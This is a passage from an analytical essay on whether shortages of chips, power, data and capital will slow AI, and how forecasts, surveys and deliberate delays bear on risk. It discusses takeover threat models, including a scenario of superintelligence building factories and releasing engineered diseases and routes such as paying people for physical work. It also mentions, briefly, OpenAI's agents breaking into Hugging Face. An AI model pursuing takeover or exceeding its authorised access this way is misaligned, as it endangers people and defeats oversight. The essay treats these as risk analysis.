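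Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips, which is possible only while other factors, such as longer training runs, make up the difference. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Companies have reason to limit the length of runs, because a model trained for several years would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

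The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the corresponding rise in computing power at 17-fold over two years. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and OpenAI was planning for more than 10 GW in 2027. These totals cover experiments and serving customers as well as training.

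Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry does. To keep quadrupling it, they would need worldwide investment in AI to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

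This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the shortage of electricity, because no engineering solution can give a company more chips than exist. But the slowdown would probably come towards the end of the decade, and it would not be a complete stop, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

### Training data

The supply of text is also growing much more slowly than compute. The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion words and would grow only 50 percent by 2030, although images, video and audio might triple the usable material.

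Companies can partly compensate for a limited supply of text by getting more out of what they have. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how to train a model when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. Repeating the data and enlarging the model, the usual responses, eventually cause overfitting: the model fits its training text too closely and does worse on new text. They avoided this by penalizing large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than is standard, and performance then kept improving as the models grew. The gains approach a limit, though, so extra compute cannot fully make up for a lack of new text.

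In much of the newer training, models attempt problems, a program grades the attempts, and the successful ones become training material. This uses a great deal of compute but does not depend on collecting more human text, so web text is a less likely bottleneck than it seemed in 2024, at least in subjects where a program can check the answers.

### Construction time and investors' patience

In 2025 Epoch AI published an argument that scaling would soon slow even without a shortage of any particular input. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once when the returns are so uncertain. They will expand by perhaps ten times, see whether it pays, and then decide whether to continue. But each expansion takes longer than the one before:

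| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

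On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. A trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive in about 2035, rather than in about 2030 as the trend implies. Under this argument, training compute itself could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two, because companies could divert chips to it from other uses.

Growth in compute spending has not slowed as predicted. The argument was based on OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year, but by November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Some construction has also sped up. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects completion in 2028.

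Investors have been less willing to wait for revenue than the argument supposed. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that programme, and lenders committed much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly. Most of the loans carry conditional guarantees from Broadcom or Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed portion of the chip loans and 8.5 percent on the portion without a guarantee, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment.

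Money could still become scarce. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June estimate that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The Information describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck and cites projected 2030 demand that would require almost $7 trillion of investment. If AI revenue disappointed, borrowers and guarantors would suffer together, because both are betting on AI. The lead-time argument has so far been wrong about timing, but it predicts the longest delays for new chip factories costing hundreds of billions of dollars, a scale companies have barely reached.

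### The slowdown that was supposed to follow GPT-5

Another forecast that circulated in 2024 gave a one-in-three chance that growth in the number of chips used for training would slow sharply right after GPT-5. The next tenfold increase would need a data centre of 1 to 2.5 GW, and none existed.

GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this partly to a shortage of chips. On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations, which could have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI could also improve its models more cheaply by training them to reason at length before answering.

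The forecasters were therefore right that hardware would be an obstacle, though it became one a model earlier than they expected. They were wrong about how long it would last, since a gigawatt data centre now exists. The episode also suggests that training compute is an unreliable measure of progress, because models kept improving while one important kind of scaling temporarily went into reverse.

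### Local opposition

Local opposition may be a harder obstacle than engineering. Some authorities have imposed moratoria on data centres, which lawsuits are challenging as unconstitutional.

A town can refuse a data centre, but the developer can try the next county or another country. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that companies proposed new sites above 100 MW at about the same record pace in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80 to 64 percent, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent. This shift is consistent with developers moving projects abroad after local refusals, but the figures do not show why they chose those regions.

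Moving still takes time, particularly when a developer has already secured land, permits and a grid connection. Linking many smaller sites makes it easier to avoid any one hostile town but requires the consent of more towns. Local opposition therefore seems likely to raise costs and delay particular projects, and to have a modest effect on the world's total compute. A state or national moratorium would be much harder to avoid. Moving is also not obviously good for safety, since it may put the machines where American courts and regulators have less influence.

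### How much time slower growth would buy

Suppose that these constraints together cut the growth of training compute from fourfold to twofold a year. A hundredfold increase would then take 6.6 years instead of 3.3. That looks like a substantial delay, but it leaves out better algorithms. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, is closer to what determines how capable a model is. If compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, the time needed for a hundredfold increase in effective compute is

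ln(100) / ln(g × a) years.

| Yearly growth of training compute | Years to a hundredfold increase, compute alone | With algorithms improving threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Fourfold | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Twofold | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| None | never | 4.2 |

With threefold algorithmic progress, the fall from fourfold to twofold growth causes a delay of about nine months instead of more than three years. The delay is about seven months if growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold, which is roughly what would happen if training compute could grow no faster than the supply of new chips.

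The threefold figure is an assumption, and some people think it is too generous. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the claim that training efficiency has been improving exponentially. Changing one growth rate and leaving the other alone is also a problem, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. It found that the largest advances had taken a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions.

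If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year, the hundredfold increase takes 3.7 years instead of 1.9, a delay of almost two years. AI that automates research could shorten the delay, though a shortage of experiments would limit how much. A delay of between nine months and two years seems a reasonable guess for this example, and it would reduce the risk only if people used the time well.

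The delay also depends on when the slowdown begins and on how much more effective compute dangerous AI would need, which nobody knows. If it would need a millionfold increase, the same slowdown would delay it by between two and five and a half years. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold a year until the end of 2029, effective compute will by then be more than 3,000 times its present level. A slowdown starting later would delay dangerous AI only if dangerous AI required a larger increase.

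## Tests of AI systems: limits other than computing power

In the autumn of 2026, critics put forward three limits on AI that more chips and electricity would not remove. Steven Pinker argues that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment, which a machine cannot replace with more thinking. Anandi Hattiangadi and five other philosophers and computer scientists say that superhuman AI may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect organisations to adapt slowly and AI to fall behind on work that no program can check.

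If any of these claims is right, the limit could hold AI back for much longer than a chip shortage would, because companies cannot overcome it just by spending more. Tests of current systems give some idea of how likely that is.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling debates with an audience vote a spectator sport and suggesting that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead. In the letter he maintains that most extinction scenarios are preposterous and gives four arguments, one of which concerns intelligence. He writes that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity and extrapolate it from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing superintelligence. Pinker thinks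 any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting on it.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that concern about AI does not depend on a theory of intelligence. In the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass people. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually but knows of no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability. Alexander also defends treating intelligence as a single quantity, at least as an approximation. Mental abilities correlate in people, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and primates. Language models show it too, since those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets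 and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

Alexander then lists times when Pinker doubted that AI would get much better, starting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 both took part in an online debate about simple sums that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander, unlike Pinker, expected larger models to get them right, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He doubted that the technology would improve exponentially, but it has improved very quickly since.

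This record is a good reason to distrust any prediction from Pinker that a particular failing will last. It weakens the argument about observation and experiment less, because counting trophies doesn't require an experiment. Alexander's correlations don't refute that argument either, since a system could be better than people at every kind of reasoning and still have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

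Pinker replied at length on 23 November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026) opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which a superintelligence covers prairies and icecaps with factories and then kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Pinker points out that *AI 2027* called 2027 the single most likely year when it was published, and that 2027 was about six weeks away when he replied, though the forecasters' median estimates were somewhat later. Missing the date by a few years would embarrass the forecasters but would not show that the event is impossible. The scenario is still a fair choice, since Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and *AI 2027* describes in detail how it might happen.

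### Hard proofs and easy questions

Mathematical results from 2026 make the idea that AI is close to a general ceiling look very weak. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. These systems may have other limits, but they are evidently not limited by how difficult a problem is for people.

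Mathematics is also close to the best case for an AI system, because it requires no experiments and a proof-checking program can test an argument automatically. Errors still get through when nobody runs that check. OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results on 6 October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

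Tests give much more support to Pinker's claim that a mechanism can be good at some problems and bad at others. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on questions that are supposed to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are in groups of four that differ only in details like names or layout. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also asked how often a model would get a whole group right four times in a row, which requires sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 86 percent on that measure.

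A fall of this kind is partly due to errors adding up over repeated tries. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on single tries. If its errors were random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 70 percent of the time. It managed 92.4 percent because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Asking it again, or taking a vote among several tries, would therefore help very little. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

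Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' remaining wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on visual ones. The human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They found counting objects easy, although it was among the models' weakest tasks. A single scale running from mice through people to superintelligence cannot describe these differences very well.

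But the weak spots are shrinking fast, as a comparison of successive versions shows.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, visual questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

Extra reasoning by an existing model did not remove the visual errors, but a new version of the model removed many of them, so it is hard to call the errors a permanent barrier.

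The test also makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. The questions are also harder for people than the name suggests. Human testers, working without tools, tried a quarter of the questions and answered 90.8 percent of them correctly, even though the researchers had already discarded those that fewer than three in four people could answer. Nobody measured how often one person would answer sixteen in a row correctly.

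### Is there a route from automated research to superintelligence?

The most prominent recent case for an intelligence explosion is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Dong Jing of the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, its central calculation is that if AI matched the best human researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models, a leading company's existing chips could supply the equivalent of at least several million such researchers. The paper estimates that the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for an explosion, are between about 1.2 and 1.9. If research were fully automated and those returns persisted, progress could be ten times faster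 within about a year and a half.

That range omits the estimate below 1 that Tadepalli lists for computer chess. The several million researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, say that Chan and colleagues predict full automation of AI research by 2028. Chan and colleagues' paper seems somewhat more cautious. In its summary, the research institute GovAI says only that some experts think full automation could come within the next few years. Jeong Seung-pil of the Korean outlet iNews24 reports a more specific forecast, that within two years AI could automate most projects that now take people months. That would also be about 2028, but automating most projects falls well short of full automation, and the remaining projects could delay the rest.

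Hattiangadi and colleagues' objection does not depend on the date. AI progress relies on improvements in many areas, including model designs, chips, data and training environments, and any of them could become a bottleneck. Some of the necessary ideas might require breakthroughs in cognitive science that nobody has made. Chan and colleagues give no precise route to general AI, and nobody else can either, because anyone who knew the route would already have followed it. Hattiangadi and colleagues question why machines built by people would know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves if people do not know how to do so. They conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe should be vanishingly small.

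The missing route is a gap in the case for an explosion. Economists estimate the returns to research from periods in which researchers found the ideas they needed. If the next idea is unusually hard to find, returns will fall below the historical range, and no one could predict the drop from the historical data.

But not knowing how to build general AI is a reason to be uncertain about when, or whether, anyone will build it, rather than almost sure that nobody will. Hattiangadi and colleagues call the claim that general AI is near "highly uncertain", which seems right, but then treat it as nearly certain to be false. Their question about machines also has at least a partial answer. OpenAI's staff did not know how to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but they built a system that solved it, so the general principle that people cannot build something better than themselves at intellectual work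 is false. Inventing a new theory of intelligence may still be a different kind of task, because there is no program to confirm that the answer is correct.

### What research agents can do so far

Some of the best evidence about automated research comes from inside the companies, which is also its main weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, looks at how often AI agents finished the tasks that the company's researchers gave them without any human help. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

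| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Success also varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

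These are estimates of success on the work that researchers chose to hand over. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they will give them more suitable tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. It could also fall for unchanged agents if growing trust leads researchers to hand over harder work. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures do not isolate changes in ability. In its previous report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with unclear outcomes. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, but a test in which a company uses AI to grade its own AI is still not independent.

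Taken at face value, the results mean that the odds of success on the shorter tasks nearly tripled in seven months. If they kept tripling every seven months, agents would succeed on roughly 70 percent of such tasks by May 2027 and close to 90 percent by the end of that year. Two data points are a poor basis for a trend, however. Even a 90 percent success rate would not amount to automated research, because a project of twenty such tasks in a row, with nobody to correct mistakes, would succeed about 12 percent of the time.

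Agents appear to lag further behind in judgement than in execution. The September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. In interviews for the November study, which The Rundown AI summarises, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". When OpenAI asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights about pretraining. If that is accurate, agents have begun to contribute to the part of research where a conceptual barrier should show up first, but this doesn't show that they can produce such insights alone.

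Anthropic's figures suggest a similar change. The company reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude counted as leading when it did most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised. That measurement also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an evaluation group independent of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95 percent range: 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR thought most informative.

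### Slow organisations and work that no program can grade

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept most of this evidence. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research. They doubt that this must end in superintelligence. In their view, people and organisations will set the pace at which AI changes the world. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

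One plausible explanation for the gap is that much of the newer training relies on problems that a program can grade, so abilities should grow fastest where such grading is possible. The mathematical proofs fit this pattern, as do the complaints about research judgement. METR's estimate covers only clearly defined tasks, and the improvement may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. OpenAI's best and worst results fit less well. Agents did worst at code for running models, which engineers can test fairly directly, and best at noticing that a training run has gone wrong, which seems to need some judgement. Whether a program can grade the work is probably one of several things that matter.

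The argument about slow organisations seems strong for hospitals, schools and government departments. It is much weaker for AI companies, where the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion runs. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October $2,400, though part of the increase reflects a move to more expensive models. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. In August OpenAI limited where its staff could run its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power devoted to that class of models fell by 59 percent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of what this freed.

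An AI company could in principle automate much of its research while organizations elsewhere in the economy were still revising their procurement rules. Their slow adoption would then limit how much power AI had when it became very capable, but would do little to delay that capability.

### Ability on a test and power in the world

All these tests measure whether a system can complete a task on a computer. Kelly and colleagues gave their models one question at a time and no tools. OpenAI's agents worked inside the company's own systems, on tasks that people had chosen, with people available to step in. A high score shows an ability that could be dangerous in some circumstances, but does not show that a system could get a factory built, keep a power station running or defeat an army.

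Pinker's point about experiment is strongest for work in the physical world. An AI building the factories in *AI 2027* could design them very quickly, but it would still have to test the designs, find out what broke and wait for parts. Engineered diseases would need testing too. AI research is mostly digital and avoids many of these delays, so they would slow a takeover more than they would slow the development of a system capable of attempting one.

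The protection this gives depends on what the system would have to discover for itself. People have already written down much about how to build factories and grow viruses, and a system could pay or persuade people to do the physical work. Unreliability gives less protection against attacks than it seems to, because an attacker with thousands of copies may need only one of them to succeed once, while a power grid operator needs a system that gets nearly everything right. On the Google test, models that often failed to get all sixteen answers right almost always got at least one right, and OpenAI's agents needed only one way into Hugging Face.

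Existing tests also can't show how much control people will choose to give AI systems. A system with no body and no ability to experiment could still come to manage a company's money, suppliers and staff if the owners found that profitable. AI gains power this way in the slow version of the argument for existential risk, and neither Pinker's limit on knowledge nor a missing theory of intelligence would do much to prevent it.

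## Surveys and forecasts: how soon, how likely, and what a delay is worth

Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, so estimates of when AI will become dangerous come from surveys or from extending trends. A late date supports the engineering argument only if the extra years make the outcome safer.

### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, most recently in 2024 (Katja Grace, *FAQ*, AI Impacts). The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and its results came out in 2026. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. They answered well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their views may have changed. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing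 or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though someone could favour that while thinking catastrophe fairly unlikely.

In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and the answers varied with the wording of the question. They asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent, even though this is a special case of the first outcome and so cannot be more likely. Depending on the question, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the risk above 10 percent (quoted in IFLScience).

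The forecast dates varied even more. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts also reports that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart and used mostly the same questions.

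About 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied to their survey. If half of those who replied put the risk above 10 percent, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. Neither extreme is plausible, but nobody knows whether the survey overstates or understates concern. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer, while people who find the questions silly may delete the invitation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey after many headlines reported a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines hid how widely individual researchers disagreed. People who publish good AI research are also not necessarily good forecasters.

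The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters put the chance of its happening by 2100 at 80 percent, which implies only about a 40 percent chance by 2047.

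The panel's shorter-term answers are hard to reconcile. At the time of the survey, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability was one that takes a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The superforecasters said 2028. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have answered each question separately.

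The Forecasting Research Institute also misread one of its own survey questions. The question asked people to predict how this panel would later judge events, but an early report treated the answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute revised the report after critics noticed the mistake.

| Who answered | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
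| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if by 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The gap between the last two rows probably exists partly because the AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit whose members already expected fast progress, and partly because it had seen several more months of evidence. Wording cannot explain the gap, because outperforming top experts sounds at least as hard as outperforming 90th-percentile professionals.

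### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

Predictions of human-level AI have often been wrong. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. More recent errors have often been underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI would do by June 2025 on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts gave chances of only 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the results that AI achieved, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more. In another of the institute's studies, most experts did not expect AI to cross a threshold relevant to biological risk until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. Steven Pinker's doubts about chatbots have also come to look mistaken, for similar reasons.

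*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a takeover by superintelligence, is harder to score. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, told Lawfare that at each point it gave the team's best guess about what would happen next. Such a story can be very unlikely as a whole. If it contained twenty steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, all twenty would happen about 1 percent of the time. One wrong detail is therefore only weak evidence against the scenario's general direction, and getting one right doesn't show that the ending is correct.

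The team moved its dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

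Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If METR is right, that speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. The team's own models had been less accurate than its scenario. In August even the most aggressive of them gave a probability below 4 percent for such a speed-up by November.

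Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several simpler methods. Most also gave 2027, and one gave mid-2028. But several of these methods use Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Other people revised their forecasts at the same time for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026) collected these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including one from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within six to twelve months.

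A forecast that moves by a year or more in three months, largely because of one report, should have wide error bars, so it would be unwise to treat 2027 as settled. It would be equally unwise to plan on 2050, because people who expected slow progress have been wrong more often in the past few years. METR's figure describes the speed of research at only one company, and none of these records shows how well anyone can predict a takeover.

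### When a later date means a lower risk

If safety researchers do s units of useful work a year and dangerous AI is T years away, they will finish s × T units before it arrives. If a chip shortage stretches T from five years to seven but also cuts s by two-sevenths, because safety experiments need chips too, the total does not change. Lawmakers and the public need few chips, so they would gain two years. They might not use the time, since slow progress could persuade people that there was nothing to worry about.

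A deliberate slowdown can avoid this problem by moving resources from one kind of work to the other. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative budget in which a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4 to 11 percent. An electricity shortage would not by itself cause this shift, and a company short of power might well cut safety research first.

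Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks the value of a delay depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show these behaviours, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk and would give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

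This seems a good argument for slowing down late, though an executive at a leading AI company has an obvious reason to prefer a late slowdown to an early pause. The argument also limits how much engineering shortages can help. A shortage that held AI at its 2023 level would have left researchers waiting for something useful to study, though lawmakers could have used the time.

Others think a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The project's plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July, would delay superintelligence until 2040. No measurement could settle this disagreement, since nobody knows how much safety work would be enough.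 But if Lifland is right, the delay of nine months to two years that slower growth in compute might cause would leave most of the danger in place.

### Rivals and spare chips

The usual objection to slowing down is that other developers would keep going. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year could therefore lose its lead to a less careful developer.

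The earlier four-premise example shows how this could cancel the benefit. With each premise at 60 percent, the risk is about 13 percent. If each extra year of safety research cuts the chance of disastrous goals by a tenth, two years bring that chance down to about 49 percent and the total risk to 10.5 percent. But if the delay also puts a more reckless company in the lead, and the chance of a dangerous deployment rises from 60 to 75 percent, the total risk returns to about 13 percent.

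Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's real advantage is its AI compute, about nine times China's, which a few months' pause would not erase. That advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies could not pool theirs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. This would help only while China was behind. Lifland accepts that the slowdown needed is much longer than the American lead, and concludes that the two countries would probably have to agree on it.

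A worldwide chip shortage, unlike a voluntary pause, holds back both careful and reckless developers, which supports the engineering argument. A local obstacle, such as a shortage of grid connections in one country, holds back only the developers there if others can still build elsewhere.

Another objection is that AI could advance suddenly when a pause ends. If a company stopped training large models for two years while its stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would restart with about six times as many chips. It might then make in one jump the progress it would otherwise have made in steps, giving researchers fewer chances to catch problems in intermediate models. A physical shortage of chips would not create this stockpile, although better algorithms could still accumulate. Larsen and Dean's proposal would have companies use more of their chips to serve customers, but a company could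 quickly switch those chips back to research once the limit ended.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The company planned to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and other projects.

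The next day Lifland published a much smaller estimate from the AI Futures Project's model, in which the pretraining delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

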